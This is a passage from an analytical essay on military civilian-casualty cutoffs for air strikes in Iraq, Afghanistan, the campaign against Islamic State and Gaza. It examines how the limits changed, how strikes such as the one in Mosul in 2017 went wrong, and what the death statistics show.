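Rumsfeld's perfect approval rate could mean that he approved strikes without much thought, or that staff officers had already dropped or redesigned the ones they expected him to refuse, leaving him good reason to approve the rest. There is some evidence that they had. The Central Command official said that planners began with more than 11,000 aim points and that many were "thrown out" or "mitigated". After a month of investigation in Iraq, Human Rights Watch concluded that air strikes had mostly caused little harm to civilians and that the estimation process had worked well for targets chosen in advance. But planners also bombed at night, used delayed fuses and dropped guided weapons in about two-thirds of cases, so the limit of 30 can explain only part of this result.

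The limit also gave staff a reason to get estimates below it. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general, told Sewall that if the estimate for a strike was 31, planners could adjust their assumptions until it fell below 30. He was describing a possibility, not a case he had seen. A cutoff should encourage some adjustments, such as choosing a smaller bomb or attacking when a street is empty. Others lower the estimate without reducing the harm, and a reviewer who never receives the file cannot tell which kind planners made. The inputs were uncertain enough to allow such changes to the estimate. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the invasion, told Defense Daily that the planners used historical census figures, which he is sure were very old.

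As Gordon describes it, the rule covered only planned air strikes. Human Rights Watch found that cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over an area, caused more civilian casualties than anything else when used in populated places. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, its researchers said they killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians. Ground forces fired most of the cluster munitions that did this harm, often at distant enemies who were shooting at them.

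Between Kosovo and Iraq, the American threshold rose from 20 to 30, and the approval authority apparently moved from the president to the defense secretary. A strike with an estimate of 25 deaths would have needed top-level approval in 1999 but not in 2003. The limit seems to have been loosened by order, though the wars were very different. In Kosovo, NATO was intervening to protect civilians and had to keep 19 governments together. In Iraq, the United States was invading to overthrow a government and had its own soldiers on the ground, whom delays would endanger. Neither Gordon nor Gersten explains why the number was 30.

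### Fifty strikes on Iraq's leaders

The hurried strikes on senior Iraqis went much worse than the planned ones. US aircraft carried out 50 of them, and none killed its target. Human Rights Watch investigated four, in which 42 civilians died:

| Place | Intended target | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid, commander in southern Iraq | 17 |
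| Al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | about 18 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad | Watban, Hussein's half-brother | 6 |

The main fault was in the intelligence. The Americans located many of these men through their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, which in a dense part of Baghdad contains many houses. The bombs that destroyed the houses in al-Mansur had a published accuracy of 13 metres, so they could hit the chosen building while the man with the phone was in another one or nowhere near.

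Haste also weakened the estimates. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate collateral damage estimates for all of these strikes because it thought there was no time. In al-Mansur, 45 minutes passed between the first report and the bombs. Sewall notes that by then planners had a simplified program that could produce an estimate in five to ten minutes, so they probably had time for the calculation. They had much less time to find out who was living in the houses.

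The casualty limit would not have stopped these four strikes even if the estimates had been perfect. Each strike killed fewer than 30 civilians, too few to require Rumsfeld's approval. If the limit had also counted the injured, one or more of the strikes might have exceeded it.

The limit also didn't prompt anyone to look at the strikes together. Proportionality depends on the advantage a commander can reasonably expect, and that expected advantage should have fallen as the failures accumulated. If each strike had had even a one-in-ten chance of killing its target, the chance of 50 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 200. Human Rights Watch argues that commanders should have reconsidered the whole set of targets long before the fiftieth attempt. They had some excuse, since Baghdad fell within three weeks and a Central Command official admitted that the process for assessing results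 was "broken" and could not keep up. Central Command responded in the Los Angeles Times that it had used "precise methodology and extreme caution" in choosing targets.

For these strikes, the cutoff served mainly as permission. A commander with an estimate of 17 civilian deaths did not have to persuade Rumsfeld that the intelligence was good enough to justify them, though that was the most important question to ask. Fifty strikes with an estimate of 30 deaths each would have added up to 1,500 expected deaths, and none would have needed his approval under the casualty rule. The known toll was a small fraction of that, but not because of the limit.

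## Can a cutoff be tightened, as in Afghanistan?

In Iraq in 2003, the limit of 30 mostly served to permit strikes. A few years later in Afghanistan, the commanders of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) tightened their rules while the war was going badly. By UN counts, air strikes killed 552 civilians in 2008 and 104 in 2014. Part of that decline came from fewer strikes. The rest seems to have come from orders about when forces could bomb at all, not from a lower casualty cutoff.

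### Why commanders wanted stricter rules

On 22 August 2008, US aircraft attacked the village of Azizabad for about two hours in pursuit of one insurgent leader. Coalition officials first reported killing 30 militants and no civilians. They later admitted to five civilian deaths and, after a second inquiry, to 33. UN investigators found convincing evidence that about 90 civilians had died.

Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, had been publicly protesting civilian deaths since 2005. General David Petraeus, who later commanded ISAF, told Kolenda, Reid and colleagues (*The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm*, 2016) that commanders would insist the dead were fighters, and that within days, probably in most cases, they would turn out not to be.

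The military argument was that these deaths helped the Taliban. General Stanley McChrystal, who took over ISAF in June 2009, believed that ISAF could win only by separating the insurgents from the population, and that winning a firefight could be a strategic loss if it turned a district against ISAF. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) reports some evidence for this. In April 2010, ISAF's counterinsurgency advisers found that attacks on coalition troops rose for fourteen weeks after ISAF killed civilians. In Iraq, a typical incident in which the coalition harmed civilians led to about two extra attacks in the district over the next two weeks.

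Another study, which Kolenda and colleagues cite, found that Taliban attacks rose for at least 90 days after an air strike whether or not it had killed civilians. If that is right, the bombing itself provoked the attacks. This finding and the earlier one are both reasons for fewer strikes, but only the earlier one is a military reason to make each strike safer.

### The tracking cell and the directives

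After Azizabad, ISAF's commander, General David McKiernan, set up the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, which began as two people with a spreadsheet of ISAF's operations. Its first purpose was to defend ISAF against allegations that strikes had killed villagers, by checking whether any unit had fired at the location. The same records showed causes of harm that nobody had been watching, such as military convoys, which killed or injured 199 civilians between 2008 and 2010. McChrystal responded with an order on safer driving. The cell gave ISAF a count of actual harm, though apparently nobody routinely compared it with the estimates made before each strike.

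The orders themselves came as "tactical directives", in which a commander explains how he wants his troops to use force. Bagshaw, in *Compilation of Military Policy and Practice* (2017), a United Nations publication, summarises the parts that ISAF released:

| Date | Commander | Main orders on air strikes and shelling |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | McNeill | Get approval and a formal collateral damage estimate before bombarding a site ahead of an assault. Bomb a compound only if it is a threat and there is no other way to protect the troops and complete the mission |
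| 2008 | McKiernan | Bomb only if there is no other way to protect the troops |
| July 2009 | McChrystal | Bomb homes only under a few conditions, which remain secret |
| August 2010 | Petraeus | Determine first that no civilians are present, with exceptions when troops are at risk |
| November 2011 | Allen | Presume that every Afghan and every compound is civilian. Inspect the site afterwards and investigate every allegation |

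None of these summaries includes a casualty cutoff. The 2010 order comes closest to a cutoff of zero, but it handles uncertainty differently. When nobody has seen who is in a house, the usual method fills the gap with a figure from a table and might produce an estimate of three, which is allowed under a cutoff of five. Under Petraeus's order, a commander who could not tell whether civilians were there could not strike, unless the exceptions for troops at risk applied. The order did not cover self-defence or strikes planned in advance, so other rules governed some of the most dangerous situations.

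The wording of the directives can't explain the whole change. The orders of 2007 and 2008 already restricted bombing but failed to stop the worst incidents, according to JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which the civilian-casualty analyst Larry Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff. Lewis identifies an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 as the turning point, after which commanders pressed the issue consistently and the United States changed its pre-deployment training. Several of the people Kolenda and colleagues interviewed also called leadership the most critical factor. But the interviewees included some of those leaders, and Kolenda had helped write McChrystal's guidance.

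### What happened to the number of deaths

Kolenda and colleagues give UN counts of civilians killed from the air and the number of flights on which a crew released at least one weapon. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Flights that released weapons | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 such flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,050 | 359 | 17.5 |
| 2010 | 2,517 | 171 | 6.8 |
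| 2011 | 2,678 | 187 | 7.0 |
| 2012 | 1,975 | 126 | 6.4 |
| 2013 | 1,407 | 118 | 8.4 |
| 2014 | 1,136 | 104 | 9.2 |

In 2010 aircrews struck 23 per cent more often than in 2009 but killed 52 per cent fewer civilians. At the 2009 rate of deaths per strike, they would have killed about 440 people instead of 171, so a lull in the bombing cannot explain the drop. Between 2009 and 2014, annual deaths fell by 255, and fewer strikes account for more of that drop. The smaller number of strikes in 2014 would have killed about 199 people at the 2009 rate. By that estimate, fewer strikes account for about 160 of the 255 fewer deaths, and safer strikes for the other 95.

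Almost all of the gain in safety came in the first year. After 2012 the rate rose by more than 40 per cent while the yearly total kept falling, so anyone who followed only the total would have missed the rise. The numbers are small, and a few bad strikes could move the rate, but a limit can loosen in this way even when the orders stay the same.

The counts by UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, leave out victims whose civilian status remains uncertain. UNAMA started its database only in January 2009, so the figure of 552 for 2008 may not be comparable with later ones. Yearly national totals also cannot show cause and effect. The political scientist Nils Weidmann told Science in 2014 that doing so takes data that vary by place as well as by time.

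Felter and Shapiro come closer, using weekly military records assembled for an earlier study, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010). In 2009, the number of civilians whom ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident fell from about 0.04 to 0.02, while the number killed or wounded by insurgents stayed near 0.15. Both figures should have fallen if the fighting had moved away from villages, so the change was probably in how ISAF fought. But the fall began in late May, before McChrystal took command and more than a month before his directive of 2 July. The figures are four-week averages, which blurs the timing a little. Even so, the shock of Bala Balouk may have mattered as much as the directive.

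The reforms greatly reduced the number of civilians killed per deadly strike, but left the chance that a strike would kill a civilian about the same. Kolenda and colleagues report that deaths per incident fell from 5.52 in 2009 to 2.19 in 2013. Dividing each year's deaths by these figures gives about 65 deadly incidents in 2009 and 54 in 2013, or 3.2 and 3.8 for every 100 flights that released weapons.

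That is roughly what one would expect if crews stopped bombing houses full of families but still sometimes mistook civilians for fighters. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which Lewis wrote with Sewall, found that the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan was mistaken identity, which stricter limits on collateral damage do little to prevent. In September 2012, with Allen's directive in force, a US aircraft bombed women gathering firewood in the mountains of Laghman province and killed seven women and girls, according to Amnesty International's *Left in the Dark* (2016).

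### "Near certainty" outside the war zones

The Obama administration's "near certainty" standard of May 2013 covered only counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, so it did not govern the war in Afghanistan. According to Kolenda and colleagues, it applied in Yemen but not in Pakistan, where the United States also carried out drone strikes.

The near-certainty standard limits the probability of harm, whereas a cutoff limits the expected number of casualties. The standard is strict about a single strike, since even one likely death rules it out. But it does not specify what "near" certainty means or how many people may die when the judgement is wrong. If it means 95 per cent, a campaign of 120 strikes could harm civilians in six of them without breaking the rule. Strikes in Afghanistan in 2009 would have met that threshold on average, since about 97 in 100 killed no civilian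 that the UN counted, yet air strikes killed 359 civilians that year.

The standard's effect in Yemen is hard to measure. By 2016 the United States had carried out more than 120 strikes there without publicly acknowledging a civilian casualty, although human rights groups and journalists had documented credible cases. Reported civilian casualties per operation rose by 5 per cent in 2013–14. The change is too small and the record too poor to prove much, but it doesn't look like a fall to near zero. According to Just Security, the first Trump administration kept the standard. Where it applied still depended on which places the government called areas of active hostilities, and a president can change those designations without changing the wording of the rule.

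### Did restraint cost soldiers their lives?

Many soldiers thought the tighter rules put them in greater danger. A US Army Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a compound whose walls were too thick for its weapons to penetrate. One man was seriously wounded. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but their superiors refused and ordered them to withdraw. In September 2009, five American servicemen, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter died in an ambush near Ganjgal while their calls for support went unanswered. Survivors blamed the new rules, but the Army's investigators blamed poor planning and a command post that failed to reassign aircraft from another operation.

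Kolenda and colleagues conclude "with high confidence" that the reforms did not endanger troops. American deaths rose sharply, but the number of troops roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, and by 2010 homemade bombs and suicide attacks caused 60 per cent of the deaths from enemy action. Air support matters most in firefights, and deaths in ground fighting, relative to the number of troops, rose 19 per cent between 2006 and 2010, then fell 22 per cent by 2012.

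These figures are less reassuring than the conclusion. The death rate peaked in 2010, when McChrystal's directive was in force until August. Kolenda and colleagues plausibly attribute the peak to troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds at the time. But the rate fell after Petraeus eased the rules for troops in danger, as the critics would also have predicted. When he arrived in July 2010, he found that subordinate commanders had been adding their own restrictions and that approvals were taking too long. The threshold had drifted in the strict direction without orders from the top. Petraeus banned the additions and stressed the right of self-defence. Civilian deaths per strike barely changed over the next two years, which suggests that the added restrictions had protected few civilians. They may also have led to some soldiers' deaths, which the national figures cannot rule out.

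The other complaint was that restraint prolonged the fighting by letting the Taliban escape. David Deptula, the general who directed the air operations centre in 2001, told Kolenda and colleagues that US forces passed up a chance to kill Mullah Omar because of "a legal fear of collateral damage", which supports Gersten's account of that night. Felter and Shapiro, who favour restraint, accept that the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban. They think this probably contributed to the rise in total civilian deaths in the first year, since insurgents caused most of them. But ISAF troops remained active, and their night raids increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010. The Taliban also launched fewer attacks near populated areas from 2010 to 2012, whereas one would expect more if villages had become safe havens.

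The clearest support for the critics came when international forces withdrew. *UN Sees Sharp Rise in Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan* (Gul, 2015) reported that civilian casualties of all kinds rose by 22 per cent in 2014, to 10,548. A UN official linked the rise to the loss of international troops and their air support, after which Afghan forces and insurgents fought more on the ground with mortars and rockets. According to UNAMA, international air operations caused only 2 per cent of that year's casualties. This is evidence about withdrawing air power rather than using it carefully, but it shows that total casualties can rise even when air operations cause few of them.

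### After the troops went home

ISAF's mission ended in December 2014, and with few foreign troops left on the ground, the coalition lost its best way of finding out whom it had killed. One study of earlier strikes had found that the first reviews of aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases that ground investigators later confirmed. At that rate, a force that relied on video alone would have recorded about a tenth of the incidents in which it harmed civilians, and could easily have believed that it was still meeting its standards.

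On 3 October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz. The American commander on the ground had relied mainly on information from Afghan partners and could not adequately distinguish the hospital from an Afghan intelligence headquarters. He also lacked the authority to order the strike. US investigators found that their own personnel had broken the rules of engagement, so the failure was in the skills and checks that had made the rules work.

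In October 2017, Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress that he had also changed the rules, dropping a requirement that enemy fighters be close to Afghan or American troops before aircraft could strike them. In 2018 the coalition dropped more than 7,000 bombs, and the staff who tracked civilian casualties, now fewer in number, fell behind with their reports. The UN counted 536 civilians killed from the air that year, almost the same as in 2008. That figure includes people killed by Afghanistan's own air force, which was also bombing by then, so we cannot tell from it how dangerous each American strike had become.

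## How did the cutoff rise against Islamic State, and why was it abolished?

When the United States and its allies began bombing Islamic State in August 2014, they used a lower cutoff than American forces had in other recent wars. In an article Military Times published in April 2016, a retired officer who had worked on targeting said the cutoff for some targets had reached 26 in Iraq after 2007 and was nine in Afghanistan in 2010. Against Islamic State it was zero for most targets. Commanders raised the cutoff in 2015 and 2016, and in April 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff removed it from their methodology.

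### From zero to ten

At first, Central Command in Florida decided on nearly every strike that put civilians at risk. Soon after the bombing spread to Syria in September 2014, targeting staff found seven buildings that Islamic State used as headquarters in Raqqa, its capital. They left the buildings alone because civilians were too close.

In autumn 2015, Central Command passed authority for many of these strikes to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the campaign. The public learned of the change only in April 2016, when six defence officials described it anonymously. They said commanders could previously accept civilian casualties only in a few very limited cases, but could now approve strikes in several areas with up to 10 expected casualties. The most senior of the six put the cutoff in the hardest-fought places at 10 or more. An area could be as small as a city block, and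 the permission might last only hours. The riskiest strikes still needed White House approval.

The next day the military confirmed that it had delegated authority to approve these strikes. But Colonel Steve Warren, the campaign's spokesman, said that the threshold for civilian casualties had not changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon denies rule change increases risk of civilian deaths*. Reports differed on who could now approve the strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that MacFarland or his deputy could, while Vanden Brook, in *Pentagon acknowledges riskier airstrikes, more civilian casualties*, reported that lower-ranking officers sometimes could. Warren added that strikes with a high expected toll still went to Florida for approval, but he did not say how high the toll had to be, as Ileri (2016) noted in *US approves airstrikes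 against Daesh that 'put civilians at risk'*.

The leak and the denial could both be true, because each level of command has its own cutoff. Suppose Central Command had always been willing to approve a strike with eight expected casualties if the target was important enough. Once MacFarland could approve that strike himself, his cutoff rose from zero to at least eight, but the most the military as a whole would accept stayed the same.

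Defense Daily dates the loosening later, reporting that the cutoff for most targets stayed at zero until the end of 2016. Peter Gersten, who had watched Mullah Omar drive away in 2001, was by now MacFarland's deputy for operations and intelligence. He told Defense Daily that the cutoff depended on the target. It would be 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. The six officials described values that also varied with place and time, so the cutoff could have been zero for most targets and 10 for a few streets in Ramadi.

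The next change came during the battle for Mosul. Until then, most requests for air strikes had gone through strike cells, remote operations rooms where officers watch video feeds, choose weapons and approve attacks. On 26 December 2016 MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, sent more advisers to the front with Iraqi units. Some of these advisers could now call in strikes without a strike cell, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq*. One adviser said such requests used to go through "a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". The Washington Times (2017) reported that the December rules let lower-level commanders authorise strikes that had previously needed approval from Townsend or other senior leaders.

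The official accounts conflicted again. Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed* reports that one spokesman confirmed the rules had changed, while another said nobody had loosened them. Defense Daily gives no figure for the cutoff after December 2016.

### A hundred requests and no refusals

Gersten sometimes needed approval for strikes above MacFarland's new limit. He told Defense Daily that when a strike would need a value of 14 or 15, he used to call MacFarland, who eventually told him to ask Central Command instead. Gersten then woke its head, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night. He said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. This account is consistent with the leaked figure of 10 for MacFarland's limit, since a value of 14 or 15 would have exceeded it.

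Gersten was probably using a figure of speech when he spoke of a hundred approvals in a row, and he was remembering events from several years before. Taken literally, his account would put the chance of a refusal below about 3 per cent, because a reviewer who refused 3 per cent of requests would approve a hundred in a row only about one time in twenty.

A limit can have an effect even when nobody refuses a request. An officer who has to wake a four-star general for approval will probably not do it for a weak target, so the worst proposals may never be submitted, as perhaps happened with Rumsfeld's limit of 30. Officials told the New York Times that commanders discarded a target if the expected toll exceeded the cutoff (Khan, 2021, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*). If they did this often, the cutoff prevented deaths that a count of approvals would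 not reveal. To find out, the military would need a record of the strikes that officers dropped or redesigned to avoid asking for approval.

By Gersten's account, the limit did not produce a second opinion. When an officer asked whether a target was worth 15 lives, Austin apparently left that officer to decide. Gersten, who approves of this, also said that discussions could take hours when there was time, so the scrutiny depended on how long the opportunity to strike lasted. For the vast majority of strikes in this war, it was brief.

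Automatic approval also makes delegation more tempting. If every request is approved, the call to Florida only adds delay, and Warren defended the 2015 change on that ground. An institution could then loosen its limit step by step, with each step seeming only to reduce paperwork.

### The house in Mosul

The cutoff could not protect civilians who were missing from the estimate. The clearest example is the strike of 17 March 2017, the deadliest for civilians that the US military has acknowledged in this war. The following account comes mainly from an American general's official inquiry, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017).

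That morning, Iraqi special forces were advancing into the al-Jadidah district of Mosul when two snipers began firing at them from the second floor of a house. Their commanders requested an air strike from a strike cell in Erbil, where staff reviewed intelligence on the area, past reports of civilians there and the position of friendly troops. Weapons specialists chose a 500-pound-class guided bomb with a delayed fuse, which they expected to affect only the second floor. Later analysis confirmed that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the house. Brigadier General John Richardson approved the strike.

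Islamic State had stored explosives at the back of the same floor, more than four times as much as the bomb contained. They went off and the house collapsed. Families were sheltering on the lower floors. The fighters had driven them from their homes, and a well-known neighbour had invited them into his. The collapse killed 101 of them, and four more people died next door. Another 36 people may have been in the house.

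Neither the drones nor the Iraqi soldiers watching the house had detected the families going in. According to Defense Daily, bad weather had prevented video surveillance for the two days before the strike. Isler's summary contains no casualty estimate, but Richardson did not know that anyone was there, so any estimate must have been far below the true number. With an estimate of zero, the strike would have passed even a cutoff of zero. Isler also found that Richardson would not have approved the strike if he had known about the crowd, so he would not have needed a cutoff to refuse it.

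A stricter rule about uncertainty, like Petraeus's 2010 order in Afghanistan, might have done more. But even that order made exceptions for troops at risk, and the Iraqi soldiers were under fire. Sending the request to a more senior officer would have helped only if the delay had turned up new information. There was little time for that, because this was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements supporting the Iraqi operation that day, an average of one every 18 minutes.

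Isler concluded that Richardson could not have predicted the civilians' presence. That may be fair to Richardson that morning, though Defense Daily notes that the information sent to Central Command beforehand conflicts on whether the risk to civilians was high. It is less convincing as a judgment of what the military as an institution could have known. Khan found that many of the deadliest strikes hit people who had gathered in one house for safety, out of sight of the drones. In July 2016, eight months before the Mosul strike, some 200 villagers were sheltering in four houses in Tokhar, in northern Syria, when American forces bombed what they took for staging areas. Khan documented more than 120 civilian deaths. The military's investigators had counted between seven and 24 and described the dead as mixed in with fighters, so the military did not learn from the strike that civilians might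 be crowded into houses.

A cutoff of zero had failed in a similar way at Hawija in 2015. The Dutch air force would carry out only strikes that were expected to kill no civilians. Khan, who obtained the American investigation, reports that planners reworked the strike with different munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The strict limit encouraged them to keep lowering the predicted toll, but changing the munitions did not address the danger from the explosives in the workshop.

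Khan's investigation indicates how common such failures were. Through lawsuits and freedom of information requests, the Times obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Khan also visited about a hundred of the sites, where failure to detect civilians contributed to nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries, secondary explosions to half, and mistaken identity to almost a third. The shares overlap because one strike can go wrong in several ways. The sites were not a random sample, and the military's own files show lower shares for all three causes. But military investigators had visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases, so the files are weak evidence of who was inside a building. In some cases, analysts had watched a place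 for as little as 11 seconds before deciding that no civilians were near.

### Did the looser limits raise the death toll?

More civilians died as the limits loosened, but the battles also moved into large cities. In December 2017 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a review of civilian casualties from 2015 to 2017. The reviewers concluded that delegating authority was not a major factor in the increase, according to The Soufan Center's *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency*.

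The published review gives little reason to rely on this finding. Just Security points out that, according to the review's first footnote, it does not try to explain why casualties rose, which makes it hard to see how the reviewers ruled out one of the possible causes. The whole section on cities is blacked out, as SJAC's *US Military Report on Civilian Casualties Fails to Address Syrian Concerns* noted. Larry Lewis, who worked on the review, told Khan that it relied mainly on interviews with the officers who assessed casualty reports, and that the final text included almost none of his own analysis of the case files. In a dissenting footnote, he and a colleague objected that interviews would miss cases of mistaken identity, because soldiers generally don't know they have made that mistake.

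Airwars, a British group that tracks reports of civilian harm and has often criticised the coalition, gives the reviewers stronger support. In January 2018, Daily Sabah (2018) reported Airwars's view that the Trump administration's scaling back of protections may have contributed to the steep rise in deaths. But a year later, when it had figures for 2018, Airwars (2019) concluded that the phase of the war was a much more likely cause. The battles for Mosul and Raqqa put many trapped civilians in the path of intense bombing, and when they ended, deaths fell back to about the level of 2015 and 2016. The known changes to the limits also came before Donald Trump took office in January 2017. Trump said that he had changed the rules of engagement, but some commanders privately disputed that he had done so in Iraq and Syria.

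Yearly totals don't show how many people died per strike. The table uses Airwars' minimum estimates and the coalition's strike counts. The 2016 strike count is an approximation that assumes a third fewer strikes than in 2017, as Airwars' figures imply, spread evenly over the year.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths (minimum) | Deaths per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 17 October 2016, before the Mosul battle | about 6,100 | 989 | 16 |
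| 2017 | 11,573 | 4,205 | 36 |
| 2018 | 3,593 | 821 | 23 |

The rate more than doubled between the first two periods, so the extra bombing in 2017 explains only part of the rise in deaths. After the big battles the rate fell by more than a third, which fits Airwars' explanation, but it stayed well above the 2016 level. Looser limits that outlasted the battles could have kept it high, as could the hard fighting for the last towns in eastern Syria. Deaths had also risen before Mosul. Airwars counted at least 712 in 2015, while the 2016 figure amounts to about 1,240 over a full year. This increase followed the first delegation of authority, but it also coincided with new ground offensives.

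These figures cannot separate the two causes, because commanders loosened the limits to fight the harder battles. Even if the battles explain most of the deaths, the limit may not have held. An institution that accepts twice as many deaths per strike because the target is a city has a looser limit in practice. It may have a good reason, since taking Mosul from Islamic State was worth more than most single strikes. But somebody should have weighed the total deaths, and a per-strike cutoff did not require that.

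The military's own counts were too low to show whether strikes were staying within its limit. In January 2019 it acknowledged 1,190 civilian deaths since 2014, while Airwars estimated at least 7,200. Khan and a sociologist had earlier investigated 103 strikes in northern Iraq on the ground. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, they found that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the Pentagon's claimed rate of about one in 155. In 2016 Warren said that delegation had not led to more civilian casualties, relying on a total of 26 killed or wounded after more than 40,000 bombs. A senior official who received daily briefings on the war told Military Times that the true figure was virtually certain to be higher.

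### Why the Pentagon dropped the number

The edition of the methodology that removed the cutoff is dated 9 April 2018, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019). The Pentagon later told Defense Daily that the removal was one of the lessons of the war against Islamic State. A spokesman said of the cutoffs, "We did not find them to be either effective or useful," but cited no study.

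The events of the campaign suggest he could have meant two things. If senior officers approved every request, the cutoff was a formality. If most of those killed were people nobody had seen, it addressed the wrong danger. Both criticisms are fair. Senior officers could have addressed the first by examining requests properly and refusing some, and planners could have addressed the second by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Instead, the Pentagon removed the cutoff and kept using the unchecked estimates. Marc Garlasco agrees that the cutoff served little purpose and gives the lack of checking as a reason.

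Sarah Holewinski defends the cutoff on the grounds that it forces officials to discuss acceptable harm. Gersten's story does not refute this, because setting a number can lead officials to have that discussion before a campaign, even if nobody later refuses a request.

Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that officers who direct a war from the air need checks because they are too far from the people below to understand what they are doing to them. He said there was "strong evidence" that harm falls when the cutoff is low, such as 1 or 5, and the message from the top is clear. The war against Islamic State is weak evidence for this, since Airwars attributed most of the rise in harm in 2017 to the kind of fighting. Afghanistan is better evidence that clear orders from the top save lives, but the orders that seem to have worked there restricted when forces could bomb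 rather than lowering a numerical limit. Woods also said he might worry less about losing the cutoff if the military calibrated its estimates and learned from its mistakes.

David Deptula, the retired Air Force general, objected that a cutoff of zero "far exceeds" what international law demands. He is right, because proportionality permits some expected civilian deaths, but a government may have military or moral reasons to be stricter than the law requires.

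Deptula's stronger claim is that the zero cutoff backfired. He argued that it slowed the campaign and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities, so a rule meant to protect civilians from bombs left more of them under Islamic State. The seven headquarters in Raqqa fit this argument, because Islamic State held the city for another three years. Iraqi forces also advanced faster in Mosul after the December 2016 directive. But the directive put more advisers at the front as well as speeding up strikes, so faster strikes may not have been the only cause. In Raqqa, bombing seven buildings in 2014 would not have freed the city, because no allied army was near it. Gersten's account also weakens Deptula's claim. If Austin always said yes, then by 2015 a strike above the cutoff needed only a phone call, and the cutoff could have prolonged the war much only by discouraging people from proposing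 strikes.

Deptula also argued that if the law forbade every strike certain to kill civilians, fighters would surround themselves with civilians, as many already had. The same reasoning applies to a zero cutoff that the enemy knows about. But Islamic State may also have gained from civilian deaths. A senior official told Military Times that the group's fighters flew their flags over residential buildings to invite strikes and then blame the coalition for the dead. Isler found that fighters in Mosul knew families were sheltering in the house where they had placed explosives and snipers. Fighters who could use the deaths as propaganda had a reason to stay among civilians even after the cutoff rose.

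## How did Israel's limits change in Gaza?

Within hours of the attack on 7 October 2023 by Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, Israel's military leaders issued an order that loosened several limits at once. Mid-ranking officers could now approve strikes in Gaza that put up to 20 civilians at risk. By comparison, in the American campaign against Islamic State, a deputy commander had to call his superiors before a strike with an expected toll of 14 or 15 civilians. The Israeli army has since acknowledged that its rules changed, but most of the details come from soldiers and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

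### Earlier limits and the Shehadeh strike

In previous wars in Gaza, officers could usually order an air strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a December 2024 New York Times investigation. Sometimes they could risk up to five and, on rare occasions, ten. But Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. A source in *A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, said the army had accepted dozens for a senior official. The limit probably varied with the target and the operation.

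According to the same investigation, each target file listed the number of civilians a strike would probably kill, and a directive of "Collateral Damage 5" authorized strikes on every target with five or fewer. An official who had worked on earlier operations said that in those operations, a strike on a house with that mark was approved only if a senior commander lived there.

The caution probably stems partly from the killing of Salah Shehadeh, who led Hamas's military wing. On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house he was staying in in Gaza City. It killed him, another Hamas member, his wife, his teenage daughter and 13 other civilians. The Israeli government's *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission* reports that a commission of inquiry concluded in 2011 that the harm was, in hindsight, disproportionate. Officials had twice called off the strike because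 the daughter was in the house, but they knew too little about the garage and huts next door, where most of the victims died. The security service had studied Shehadeh for a long time but had only a few days to find out who lived around him. Most of the senior officials said they would have cancelled the strike if they had foreseen the toll.

The strike caused an outcry in Israel and affected at least one later decision. In 2003 Hamas's leaders, including Mohammed Deif, met in a residential building in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Shlomi Eldar, whose book +972 Magazine cites, wrote that the army used a quarter-ton bomb because it feared a repeat of the Shehadeh strike. The bomb was too small, and the leaders escaped.

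The commission found that the security forces had written the lessons into their training and regulations. It recommended better intelligence about a target's neighbours and a transcript of every deliberation, but it did not propose a casualty number. It also accepted that officials might shorten the procedures under pressure, provided they kept to the essence of the law. Israel was already less cautious in the 2014 war, when 606 of the Palestinians who died belonged to families whose homes it had bombed.

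### The order of 7 October

Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, and took more than 250 hostages. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarizes the New York Times' findings from interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. A senior officer told the Times that military leaders changed the rules because they believed Israel faced an existential threat.

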